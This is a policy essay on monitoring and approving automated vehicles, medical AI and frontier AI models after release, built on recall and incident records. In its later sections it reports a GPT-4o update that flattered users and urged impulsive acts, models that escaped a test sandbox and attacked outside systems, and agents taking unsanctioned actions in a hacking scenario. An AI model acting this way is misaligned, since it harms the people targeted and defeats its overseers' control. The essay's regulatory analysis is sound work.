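Incident reports help only if the authority can calculate an incident rate from them. This requires data on exposure, such as how far the cars drove or how many scans the software read, with which version and in what conditions. The authority also needs a definition of an incident that the maker cannot reinterpret later, and reporting deadlines short enough that outsiders hear of a fault before it has spread through a fleet. Because the maker writes the reports, the authority must be able to test products itself. It also needs graduated powers, because if it can only withdraw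 an approval altogether, it will hesitate to act on a fault that affects one type of road.

### What 24 million kilometres can prove

RDW reported that by June 2026 Dutch Teslas had driven about 24 million km with FSD without a relevant incident. Standard statistical methods give the highest incident rate consistent with that record.

Suppose incidents happen at random, at a constant rate of λ per kilometre. The chance of seeing none in d kilometres is then e^(−λd). Statisticians usually set the upper limit on λ at the rate where this chance falls to 5%. Since e^(−3) is about 0.05, the limit is 3/d, a result known as the rule of three. For 24 million km without an incident, the limit is one incident per 8 million km.

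Deaths are far rarer than that. Nearly 20,000 people die on EU roads each year, and traffic totals between 3 and 4 trillion vehicle-kilometres, so there is roughly one death per 150 to 200 million km. No exact figure exists because some member states don't measure their traffic well. The table uses 200 million km.

| Distance driven without a death | Highest death rate consistent with it | Multiple of the EU average |
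|---|---|---|
| 4 million km | One per 1.3 million km | 150 |
| 24 million km | One per 8 million km | 25 |
| 600 million km | One per 200 million km | 1 |

A system as deadly as average EU traffic would have an 89% chance of driving 24 million km without a death, and a system five times as deadly would have a 55% chance. At the pace of its first ten weeks, the Dutch fleet would need nearly five years to reach 600 million km, or less if it grows.

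Even 600 million km is a poor test, because a good system would often fail it. If FSD halved the death rate, the expected number of deaths over that distance would still be 1.5, and the chance of none would be only 22%. The fleet would have to drive about 3.9 billion km to have an 80% chance of showing that such a system beats the average. The average is also easy for a new car to beat, since it includes old vehicles and the deaths of motorcyclists.

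Authorities can learn faster from more common events. Suppose ordinary cars have a crash that sets off an airbag once every 2 million km. At that rate, a fleet that drove 24 million km would have 12 such crashes on average, so chance would be unlikely to explain a total of only four. There is also much less room to argue about whether an airbag went off than about whether an incident was "relevant". Authorities would still have to compare driving on the same types of road.

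### When the software changes

The rule of three assumes that the same software drove every kilometre. If Tesla had released six versions over those 24 million km, each driven equally far, the latest would have driven only 4 million km. An authority can count the earlier distance only if it has reason to think the updates since then did not change the relevant behaviour.

A Waymo recall shows how that assumption can fail. Waymo's driverless cars have a feature that stops them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed, the feature caused no problems around school buses until a software release on 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predict what other road users will do. After that, a car that had stopped for a school bus sometimes classified itself as an obstruction and drove on while the bus's red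 lights were still flashing. The release introduced the fault, so the fleet's earlier record could not have revealed it.

Most of the fleet received the release in mid-September, and the first known event came on 22 September. Waymo's engineers found the cause in October while investigating a rise in the number of cars passing stopped buses. Between 5 and 17 November the company sent a fix to all 3,067 affected vehicles. Police had issued 12 citations by then, but no car had hit anyone.

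Makers often release an update to a few cars first, which limits the harm a bad version can do but also slows detection. At the Dutch rate of use, a fault that occurs once per million kilometres would take about three days on average to appear among 40,000 cars, and about 42 weeks in a trial group of 400. A staged release therefore works well for frequent faults, but rare ones mostly appear after the whole fleet has the update.

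### The diesel engines that recognised their test

Monitoring also has to catch products that behave differently during approval tests than in use, such as millions of the cars Volkswagen sold. American law lets carmakers certify the safety of their own vehicles, but it requires them to obtain a certificate from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) for a car's emissions before selling it. The certificate depended on laboratory tests in which the car ran on rollers through a published sequence of speeds.

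Volkswagen's engine software tracked the steering wheel's position, the car's speed, the engine's running time and the air pressure. In the official emissions test, the car runs on rollers, so the wheels turn but nobody steers, and the speed follows a set sequence. When the readings fitted that pattern, the software ran the emissions controls in full. Otherwise it switched to a second setting, in which the controls on nitrogen oxides were much less effective.

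Researchers at West Virginia University used portable equipment to measure emissions from three diesel cars on ordinary roads instead of in a laboratory, and published the results in 2014. One Volkswagen exceeded the American limit for nitrogen oxides by a factor of 15 to 35, and another by a factor of 5 to 20. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit.

Volkswagen blamed technical problems and in December 2014 recalled the American cars for a software update. California's air regulator tested updated cars and found little improvement. The company admitted what it had done in September 2015, after the regulators made clear they would not certify its 2016 diesels without an explanation. The EPA said the cars emitted up to 40 times the limit. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software designed to cheat emissions tests.

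European authorities had approved most of those cars, and many other makers' diesels also emitted several times the limit on the road. Since September 2017, new types of car have had to pass an emissions test on public roads as well as one in the laboratory. Portable equipment measures the car's emissions while it is driven for about an hour and a half to two hours in towns, in the countryside and on motorways. At first, a car could emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit for nitrogen oxides on the road, or 168 mg/km for a diesel instead of 80. The EU later reduced this allowance.

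The EU's 2018 type-approval regulation also added checks on cars already on sale. Each member state must test at least one vehicle for every 40,000 newly registered the year before, and at least five in total. The Commission can run its own tests and fine a manufacturer up to €30,000 per vehicle.

A country that registers 2.8 million vehicles a year has to test only 70. Even one car can reveal a software flaw if the examiner tests it in the right conditions, because every copy of the program has the same flaw. Testing a thousand more cars on the official rollers would have found nothing. For software, an authority therefore gains more from varying its tests than from testing more vehicles.

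Volkswagen's engineers added their switch on purpose, and an investigator who found the code could read it. A learned driving model could come to behave differently in tests than on the road without anyone intending it, for instance if its developers tuned it heavily on the dummy cars and pedestrians that laboratories use. No line of code would show the difference, so comparing the model's behaviour on the track and on the road may be the only way to find it.

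### Tesla's Autopilot recall

In December 2023 Tesla recalled about 2 million cars in the United States to limit misuse of Autopilot, its older driver assistance system, according to ABC17 News' *Safety regulator probing whether Tesla’s recall of 2 million vehicles with Autopilot*. Tesla conceded in its filing that the system's controls might not be enough to stop drivers from misusing it. The remedy was an over-the-air update that included stricter checks on the driver's attention.

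NHTSA had spent more than two years investigating. According to IoT World Today's *Tesla Faces New Probe Into Autopilot Recall*, it reviewed 956 crashes and excluded more than half because the data were insufficient, Autopilot was not in use, someone else was at fault or the crash was not relevant. From the rest, NHTSA concluded that Autopilot's controls and warnings were insufficient in some circumstances for a system that needs constant supervision.

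The agency closed that investigation in April 2024 and immediately opened another into whether the remedy worked. It had already found 20 crashes of cars with the update installed. Its preliminary analysis indicated that in five of these the driver had inadvertently cancelled the automatic steering while the cruise control stayed on. NHTSA also tested cars with the driver-facing camera covered, and found no difference between the old and new software in when the warnings began.

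Fortune (2024) reported that owners had to turn on one of the remedy's new functions themselves. It slows the car more noticeably when Autopilot switches off, so that the driver realises it is time to take over. Owners could also easily reverse part of the remedy, and Tesla itself changed the stricter attention checks after releasing them. An inspector's finding in January that the car was fixed could therefore have been wrong by March.

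Twenty crashes do not prove that the remedy failed, because the regulator didn't know how far the updated cars had driven on Autopilot and so couldn't tell whether 20 was many. IoT World Today reported that the regulator had to ask Tesla for the mileage since the update, and for the number of warnings and suspensions the system had issued to inattentive drivers. Tesla had meanwhile sent out further safety updates outside the recall, including one meant to reduce crashes on wet roads. If crashes then fell, it would be hard to tell which update had caused the drop.

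The record might have been much clearer if, from the day of the recall, NHTSA had required Tesla to report monthly mileage and crashes by software version, data the company already collects.

### Waymo's freeway recalls

Waymo is close to the best case for remote repair. It owns its American robotaxis, so it does not depend on other owners to install updates, and it knows which software each car is running.

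On 11 and 19 April 2026, six Waymo cars drove past closure signs into freeway construction zones in Phoenix. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had made operational changes. On 18 May, seven more drove between the cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), again filed by Waymo, attributes the entries to software that failed to recognise the zones or gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards. Waymo took its cars off freeways, decided on a recall on 8 June, began to resume freeway rides on 25 June, and had updated all 3,871 vehicles by 29 June.

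The update did not solve the problem. Waymo counted eight more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). In a separate incident that month, a car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) then restricted Waymo's permit from 11 November, barring its driverless cars from the state's freeways. A DMV spokesperson called the operations "an imminent hazard to public safety" and said the latest incidents came after earlier restrictions and corrections, as KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reported. Waymo must show that its system can reliably handle construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards before the DMV lifts the ban. The company also stopped freeway rides in its other markets, its second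 such pause of the year, but kept driving on city streets, according to Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

Later in November, Waymo filed two recalls, each covering 4,488 vehicles. One was for cars that did not stay stopped for police hand signals, a fault that a software update had already fixed. The other was for the closed lanes, and the only remedy so far is to keep the cars off freeways.

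None of the autumn incursions caused a collision or an injury. Waymo says its cars have 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. That may well be true, but a monitoring scheme that counts only crashes would have recorded nothing on those freeways in October. The incursions still put road workers standing behind cones at risk, and a low overall crash rate doesn't measure that risk. The definition of an incident therefore has to include dangerous behaviour even when it harms no one.

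The dates in Waymo's filings also show a weakness in American reporting deadlines. A manufacturer must report a safety defect within five working days of deciding that one exists. Waymo made that decision 71 days after the first known event for the school bus fault, and 58 days after for the construction zone fault. It acted on both faults in the meantime, so the delay may have done little harm. Under the same rule, a less careful company could delay reporting a fault while it decided whether the fault was a safety defect.

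Waymo has also recalled cars before a repair was finished. On faster roads, its software might slow for a flooded lane but not stop, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). By 20 April the company had updated the cars' maps and tightened the limits on driving in bad weather, and NHTSA told it to file an amended report describing the final remedy. Restricting the cars first seems right, because a company can narrow the conditions in which they drive within days, while new software takes weeks and may not work, as with the construction zones.

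California can impose such limits because it licenses driverless operation separately from the federal safety standards. The state can restrict where a vehicle may go without proof of a defect. According to Sierra Daily News, its updated regulations also expand data reporting and let local emergency officials declare temporary zones that the cars must leave or avoid.

### The Cybercab

Under self-certification, the regulator may start investigating a product only when it is in use. Tesla began carrying paying passengers in its Cybercab in Austin, Texas, on 3 September 2026. The car has no permanently attached steering wheel, pedals or mirrors, yet Tesla had certified that it met every applicable federal standard. NHTSA opened an investigation the same day, covering an estimated 1,000 vehicles.

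The investigation concerns paperwork and law more than driving. According to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), the agency will examine the technical data behind the certification and how much the certification relied on Tesla's decision that some standards did not apply. If a rule on brake pedals applies only to cars with pedals, a manufacturer could comply by leaving the pedal out. The agency presumably wants to settle whether the rules can be read that way.

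Another robotaxi company, Zoox, took the slower route of petitioning NHTSA, which approved its request in July (Stan, 2026, *Tesla self-certified the Cybercab. NHTSA is now investigating*). NHTSA has begun eight rule changes, on subjects including brake pedals, wipers and mirrors, but the existing standards apply until it finishes them (Xinhua, 2026, *U.S. regulator opens probe into Tesla Cybercab self-certification*). If Tesla's reading is upheld, Zoox may have waited for permission it didn't need, and other companies will have a reason to self-certify instead of petitioning.

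In September a member of the public petitioned NHTSA to investigate Tesla's robotaxis, including Cybercabs, for speeding in active school zones, and supplied links to three videos. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) lists four reports of the problem, none of them from the manufacturer. Three videos cannot establish how often the cars speed, but Tesla could probably find out quickly from its logs. NHTSA has not yet decided whether to grant the petition.

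### Recalls of medical AI

Medical devices have a longer record of this kind. Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, checked 950 FDA-cleared AI devices against the agency's recall database in November 2024. Sixty devices (6.3%) accounted for 182 recalls. The most common cause was an error in diagnosis or measurement, with 109 recalls.

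Of the 182 recalls, 79 (43.4%) came within a year of clearance, which Lee and colleagues put at about double the rate for all 510(k) devices. That percentage is a share of recalls, and the recalled devices averaged three recalls each. Counted by device, 96.6% had no recall in their first year and 91.8% had none in their first five. Many of the devices were also too new to have had late recalls, which makes the early share look larger. Still, a fault that appears within months was probably there at clearance, and a better test might have caught it.

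Devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7), after adjustment for company type, medical specialty and period of clearance. This is a reason to ask for validation, but it does not prove that validation prevents recalls, because a company that tests its product on patient data may also be more careful in other ways. Among recalled devices, those tested in prospective trials had about as many recalls each (2.0) as those tested only on existing data (1.9).

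The link with ownership was stronger. Publicly traded companies made 53.2% of the devices but accounted for 91.8% of the recalls. Lee and colleagues suggest that pressure from investors may hurry launches. It is at least as likely that large companies sell more units and have more staff to find and report faults. Some of the difference would then reflect better detection, since a low recall count can mean either that a product is good or that its maker isn't looking for faults.

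When the study ended, 108 of the recalls were still open, 20 of them after more than three years. A recall stays open until the FDA closes it, so some of those devices may already have been repaired. The study also leaves out software updates that nobody labelled a recall, and there could be many of these for products that makers can fix remotely.

Lee and colleagues propose clearances that lapse unless the maker supplies confirmatory data. This would usefully shift the burden from the FDA, which now has to find a reason to act against a device, to the maker, which would have to find the evidence to keep selling it.

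### Drift without an update

A locked model can also get worse when its surroundings change, for example when a hospital buys a new scanner or starts to treat older patients. In April 2020 the University of Michigan's hospital switched off an alarm for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, after the pandemic changed its mix of patients and the alarm began to sound without good reason.

Missed diagnoses are harder to notice than false alarms, which annoy people. To measure them, a hospital must find out whether patients whom the software cleared had the disease. If the nodule detector's sensitivity fell from 90% to 85%, it would take about 250 confirmed nodules to detect the fall, with the same error rates as in the maker's plan. A hospital that reads 100 scans a week, one in 20 of them with a nodule, would need 50 weeks to collect that many.

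Twenty such hospitals that pooled their results would need two and a half weeks. But if the cause was a new scanner at one of them, the pooled figure would fall by only a quarter of a point, and nobody would notice. Monitoring for drift therefore needs both the pooled figure and separate figures for each site and scanner, though the separate figures will always be slow to reveal drift.

Regulators should expect ordinary incident reports to heavily undercount the cancers that software misses on scans. A doctor who learns that a patient has advanced lung cancer may never connect it with a scan that software read 18 months earlier. Even a doctor who makes the connection would have trouble telling whether the software erred or the nodule was too faint to see. Instead of waiting for complaints, regulators could pay a few hospitals to check a random sample of scans that the software cleared.

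### How much fast repair is worth

Makers can reasonably point out that remote updates have made recalls faster and more complete. Waymo decided on its school-bus fix on 30 October 2025 and had installed it on every car 18 days later. Owners of a car with a faulty brake hose have to book a garage, and many never do. On this argument, authorities can accept more uncertainty before approval if faults can be repaired that quickly.

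The argument holds for faults that someone notices quickly and that do little harm in the meantime, but not where detection takes far longer than repair. The updates in the Autopilot recall took little time to send, but they came after more than two years of investigation. The maker of a nodule detector could replace the model overnight, but this would not help patients whose tumours the old model had missed during the previous year.

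Fast repair can also hide faults. A maker that corrects a problem in its next routine release may never report it, and the authority then lacks information it needs to judge the maker's testing. Waymo deserves some credit for filing its school-bus recall even though every car already had the fix. A rule that required reports only of unrepaired faults would not have required that filing.

Confidentiality makes outside checks even harder. In October 2025, two Tesla Model 3s stopped in live freeway lanes, one in Florida and one in Arizona, and other vehicles hit them, killing both drivers. Tesla's reports to NHTSA confirm that a driver assistance system was engaged in each car. In both reports, Tesla redacted the account of the crash, the software version and whether the car was within its intended operating area, according to *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes*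 (Popa, 2026). Such systems are often designed to stop the car if the driver stops responding, so each car may have stopped for that reason or because of a fault. Without the redacted details, outsiders cannot tell which, or whether both cars ran the same software version.

Authorities could publish the software version involved in every serious incident, since this would give competitors almost no useful information. If they also published the distance vehicles had driven on each version, outside researchers could calculate serious-incident rates and notice when a new release raised them.

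Authorities could also decide in advance what a maker must be able to switch off. Waymo, for example, can stop its cars from using freeways while keeping them in service on other roads. An approval could list such limits and the events that would trigger them, so that the restrictions could take effect before the parties agree on the cause of a fault. The EU could start with its exemption for FSD, since Article 39 leaves open whether Tesla would have to switch the system off after a refusal.

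## How frontier models change after release, and what current rules require

A new release of driving software or a scan-reading model has a version number and a date, so an authority can at least ask which version was running. Frontier models also change through new releases, but they can also change while their weights (their parameters) stay the same. For example, a developer can rewrite the instructions a model receives, a customer can connect it to a company's email system, or a user can find a way around its refusals.

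### Seven kinds of change

| Change | Who makes it | What the developer can see | What a regulator can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| New weights under the same name | The developer | The change, but not all its effects | What the developer reports |
| New system instructions | The developer, or a business that builds on the model | Its own text, and its customers' text if it hosts the model | The developer's text, if a report includes it |
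| New tools or agent software | The developer, businesses and users | Requests that pass through its servers, but not always what the software does with the answers | Very little |
| More computation per answer | The developer or the customer | All use on its own servers | What the developer reports |
| Fine-tuning by others | Customers, or anyone with a copy of the weights | Training on its own servers only | Almost nothing, unless the modifier has to notify |
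| Altered safeguards | The developer, or people who evade or remove them | Its own changes and some attempts at evasion | What the developer reports and testers find |
| Discovery of an ability the model already had | Nobody changes the model | What its logs show or the discoverer reveals | The same, usually later |

System instructions are text that the developer or a business customer puts before the user's message, for example telling the model not to give legal advice. New instructions can take effect for everyone at once. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of examples. Some developers sell it as a service and can check the examples their customers supply. If a developer publishes the weights, anyone with suitable computers can fine-tune the model, and the developer may never find out.

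Tools let a model take actions as well as give answers. A model that only writes text can describe how to break into a server. Agent software lets the same model, with unchanged weights, run commands, read the results and try again, so it can attempt the attack itself.

Extra computation can also add capability. Suppose a model solves a hacking exercise on one attempt in ten. With five attempts, its chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%, and with fifty it is 99.5%. This assumes that the attempts are independent and that the successful one can be identified, as it can when a break-in gives access to a server. In practice a model tends to repeat its mistakes, so the gain is usually smaller. Even so, a customer who pays for fifty attempts may have a much more capable system than the one an evaluator tested with five.

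Type approval deals with variation by testing the variant likely to perform worst. The nearest equivalent for AI models is elicitation, in which evaluators try to draw out everything a model can do. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), the EU's code of practice expects developers to match the abilities of likely misusers, for instance by varying the computation, tools, agent software, prompts and fine-tuning.

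Evaluators can try only the methods they know, so they miss abilities that later tools and extra attempts reveal. Users keep inventing new methods for as long as the model is available. When a user finds an ability that nobody had tested, there is no modification to report, because the model has not changed.

### OpenAI's GPT-4o update

An update to OpenAI's GPT-4o in April 2025 shows how much can change under one name. OpenAI had released five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness since adding it to ChatGPT the previous May. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time of the April update, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI's longer *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains what went wrong with that update.

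After a model's initial training, OpenAI shapes its behaviour by having it write answers, scoring them with several reward signals, and adjusting the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The April update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and recent data. One was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. In its early assessment, OpenAI said each change had looked beneficial on its own, but together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

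The update generally did well in OpenAI's automated tests, including those of behaviour, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a release mostly covered malicious users and high-stakes questions on subjects such as suicide. None of the release tests specifically measured sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear, although OpenAI had discussed the risk for some time. Some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI weighed their impressions against the good test and trial results and decided to release the update, a decision it later called wrong.

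The user trial was weak evidence because it measured much the same thing as the new reward signal. OpenAI had trained the model partly to win users' approval, so their approval was to be expected. An outside examiner with a fixed list of tests would probably have passed the update too, unless the list included a test for sycophancy. It would have been better to give the old and new versions the same prompts and read the answers that differed, as with the retrained pedestrian detector.

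The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the system instructions late that night to limit the harm, and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The whole episode lasted about five days, while Waymo needed 18 days to install its school-bus fix after deciding on it. OpenAI could act quickly because it ran the model on its own servers and still had the old version.

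OpenAI has since promised to let behavioural problems block a release even when the measurements look good. It also promised to announce subtle updates, which it had not done in this case.

### What triggers a duty in the EU

The laws described here impose duties when certain events occur, such as a release, a large training run or an accident, but none requires type approval for frontier models.

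The EU's AI Act goes furthest. Its rules for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The heaviest duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic calculations). The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross this threshold, which may be before training ends.

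The European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat everything a developer builds from one large initial training run as the same model, before and after release. On this reading, successive updates of GPT-4o from the same initial run would all be one model. An update therefore never starts a new approval process, which avoids the dispute between device makers and the FDA over when an altered product needs a new review. Instead, the developer has to assess and reduce the model's risks continuously.

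*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out one way of doing this. The code is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't follow it has to show that it complies by other adequate means. A developer that signs must write a Model Report for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. In the report, which is in effect a safety case, the developer explains why the model's risks are acceptable and lists the foreseeable conditions under which that explanation would fail. The report also includes the system instructions, the relevant test results, and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test.

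The developer must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the explanation. The code's examples include further training, additional tools, more computation per answer, new uses and serious incidents. A strength of this requirement is that it covers changes that don't alter the model's weights. If the developer makes such a change deliberately, it must complete a full risk assessment and update the report before releasing the change. It must also update the report on its most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions.

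Parts of the code resemble the medical rules. The developer has to describe how it plans to develop the model over the next six months and how future versions may differ, much as an FDA change control plan begins with a list of modifications. But the developer does not have to set pass marks for those versions in advance, and the AI Office does not authorise the plan. A developer can also skip the six-monthly update if it shows that its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model, much like the comparison with a predicate device in a 510(k) submission.

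The AI Office does not have to approve the report before the model goes on sale. The developer must submit it by the day of release, or up to 15 business days later if the office has received an interim version and believes the developer is acting in good faith.

The developer is also the first to judge a change, as a carmaker is under UN Regulation No. 156. OpenAI expected its April 2025 update to be fairly subtle. The code did not exist yet, but even if it had, the company might have concluded that its risk assessment still held and released the update without telling the AI Office first.

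Much depends on whether the office can find out what developers don't report. The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* reported that the office can demand documents, evaluate models, request access to them and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover, and put the unit responsible at 36 people. Fortune (2026) reported that the Commission was adding 38 people, can interview company staff and has set up a tool for whistleblowers. The experts who led the drafting of the code's safety chapter had wanted 100 people in the AI safety unit alone, according to their statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

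Commentators disagree about how far these powers go. Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer at the Irish firm William Fry, told MLex (2026) that the AI Office cannot restrict models from the European market and that its strongest power is to impose fines. But the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) lists recalls among the enforcement actions available from August 2026. Scannell also argued that removing a model from sale does little if it remains available on the internet, and this practical point is harder to answer.

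### When another company modifies the model

According to the Commission, a company that modifies another developer's model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's working test is whether the modification used more than a third of the computation that went into training the original.

For example, if a model took 6 × 10²⁵ operations to train, the threshold is 2 × 10²⁵. If the modifier cannot find out or estimate the original figure, it uses a third of the systemic-risk threshold, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴. A company that exceeds the threshold when modifying a systemic-risk model must notify the Commission and meet the duties that apply to such models, though its documentation only has to cover the modification.

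The test is easy to apply, but it measures the compute used in a modification rather than the resulting change in risk. Fine-tuning the same model with 10²¹ operations to remove its refusals to help with weapons would use only 1/20,000 of the threshold, yet could make the model far more dangerous. The Commission could fall back on its broader criterion of a significant change in risk, but its FAQ says that companies become providers "only in exceptional circumstances", specifically when they cross the one-third threshold. According to the guidelines, few modifications may do so at present.

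The limit protects thousands of small companies from rules meant for a few large ones. A business that adapts a model to answer questions about its own products should not have to assess the risk of biological weapons. But a test based only on computation cannot distinguish that business from one that removes a model's safeguards.

Responsibility is less clear when a customer fine-tunes a model through the developer's own service. The guidelines suggest that control of the weights may help determine who made the modification. If the developer counts as the modifier, the fine-tuned version remains part of the developer's model, and the developer's continuous duties apply to that version.

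### California and New York

California's governor approved the state's frontier AI law, *SB 53* (California Legislature, 2025), in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The law requires a developer to publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one (quoted in Goodwin, 2025). A large round of retraining would probably qualify. It is less clear whether giving a model new tools or more computation per answer modifies it at all, and the developer has to decide that before it publishes anything.

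Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, review it every year and publish any material change within 30 days, according to the National Law Review. A catastrophe here means death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The harm from a flattering chatbot, spread over many separate conversations, would not fit that definition. ZwillGen, a law firm, notes that the legislature left out the annual outside audits and shutdown capability that an earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required.

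New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 and signed amendments in March 2026 that aligned it with California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Large developers will have to publish their safety protocols and report sufficiently serious incidents to the state within 72 hours of discovering them, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models* explains. The state's Department of Financial Services will have broad power to make rules under the Act, which might let it clarify which modifications matter.

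The governor's signing memorandum also covers models that others have modified. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) quotes a provision that lets a developer describe the limits of what it knows in its incident report when an unaffiliated third party has modified the model. This is realistic, but the state may then receive a report from a company that cannot explain the incident, and none from the third party that made the change.

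### Voluntary access and the June export order

The US federal government has no comparable statute for frontier models. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order asking developers to give the government access to their most advanced models for up to 30 days before release, according to the Al Habtoor Research Centre. The order expressly does not create a mandatory licensing requirement. Just Security argued that the administration could not lawfully have created a licensing system unless an existing statute allowed it or Congress passed a new one.

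The government could also act under export-control law, which the Commerce Department used on 12 June to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, including Claude Fable 5, the publicly accessible version of Claude Mythos 5. The Brennan Center (2026) described the measure as a chaotic ban on foreigners using Fable. Americans lost access too, presumably because a company that cannot check every user's nationality may have to switch a model off for everyone. Both models returned on 1 July.

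Two weeks after the order, OpenAI confirmed that, under pressure from the administration, it would initially offer GPT-5.6 only to a limited number of government-vetted organisations. The company said it did not believe this should become "the long-term default" (RANE, 2026).

The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the government's framework voluntary "in name only". The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), from a think tank on the other side of American politics, had reached much the same conclusion in June, citing the treatment of Fable and GPT-5.6. The argument is persuasive because, although a developer may be free to refuse early access, it now knows that the government can have a model withdrawn after release, which gives it a strong reason to seek approval first.

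A licence of this kind still differs from type approval, because a carmaker can read the rules its product must meet. The administration reportedly finished its framework in early August but declined to publish it, so outsiders cannot tell what a model must do to pass or which later changes would need another review. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the result arbitrary and suggested that the withdrawal had more to do with a feud over military use of Claude than with fear of the model. Nobody outside the government can properly check this without published criteria.

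### When the harm comes before release

Most of these duties centre on release, but in the summer of 2026 models caused harm while developers were still testing them. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a sealed test environment and found previously unknown software flaws, according to Faegre Drinker's *Artificial Intelligence Briefing* (2026). The models attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On 30 July Anthropic said that some of its models had hacked into three companies' systems during cybersecurity tests, according to Foo's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (Reuters). Another incident involving OpenAI's models, aimed at a German website, became public around the start of September.

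The UK's AI Security Institute ran a fictional hacking scenario 122 times with agents powered by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It found 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of the runs, 17 of them by Anthropic's agent, according to a Reuters report carried by Euronext. Some agents directed sustained and potentially harmful activity at real people and organisations. At that rate of about 8% of runs, an evaluator who stopped after ten runs would have a 43% chance of seeing no unsanctioned actions.

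A prototype car cannot easily leave a closed test track, and its maker normally needs permission to drive it on public roads. An AI model under test, however, is contained mainly by software, so the skills that a cybersecurity test measures could also help it escape.

It is unclear whether the AI Act applies to such tests. The Act exempts "research, testing and development" of models that are not yet on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. The drafters probably had in mind a developer that chooses to test in the real world, rather than a model that gets there by itself. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that some lawyers say the exemption covers this testing, so the Act does not apply. Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, told MLex that the Act would need updating if the exemption were that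 broad. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute argued that the exemption cannot create a "regulatory black hole" once an experimental agent leaves a controlled environment.

The Commission told MLex that internal use of a model, such as this testing, might count as placing it on the market. Its guidelines apply that reading when the model is used in internal processes that are essential for providing a product or service to others. That would cover a company that already uses an unreleased model to write code for its products. It fits safety testing less well, because if every test needed for a release counted as placing the model on the market, the exemption would cover almost nothing.

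The Commission may have a stronger case against OpenAI. MLex described the models in the Hugging Face attack as unreleased, but Faegre Drinker identified them as GPT-5.6 Sol and "a more powerful unreleased model", which implies that Sol was already available. If Sol was on the EU market, the Commission's guidelines treat it as one model throughout its development and use, and OpenAI could hardly call it a research prototype.

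The code of practice is clearer than the Act on this point. Its signatories accept that risk management covers development before release, and they commit to sending an initial report within five days of learning that their model was involved in a serious cybersecurity breach. California's law also requires a large developer's framework to cover catastrophic risk from internal use, according to Mayer Brown (2025). But a break-in that injures nobody and does less than $1 billion in damage does not meet the law's definition of a catastrophe.

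OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily gave the AI Office documents. Constantin, citing Euronews, reported that the office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests for information. On 6 December, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies and that formal investigations could open that month or in January. People familiar with the matter had told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment even if they happened during internal research. A fine may also be harder to impose because both companies disclosed their first incidents in July, days before the Commission's enforcement powers began.

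## Which approval mechanisms could work for frontier models

Developers of frontier models already write documents much like safety cases, report some incidents and, in the United States, sometimes wait for the government's consent before releasing a model. No country has combined these practices into an approval system with published rules. Researchers have proposed several designs, and experience with cars and medical devices gives some idea of which parts of these designs would work.

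### Proposals to certify models before release

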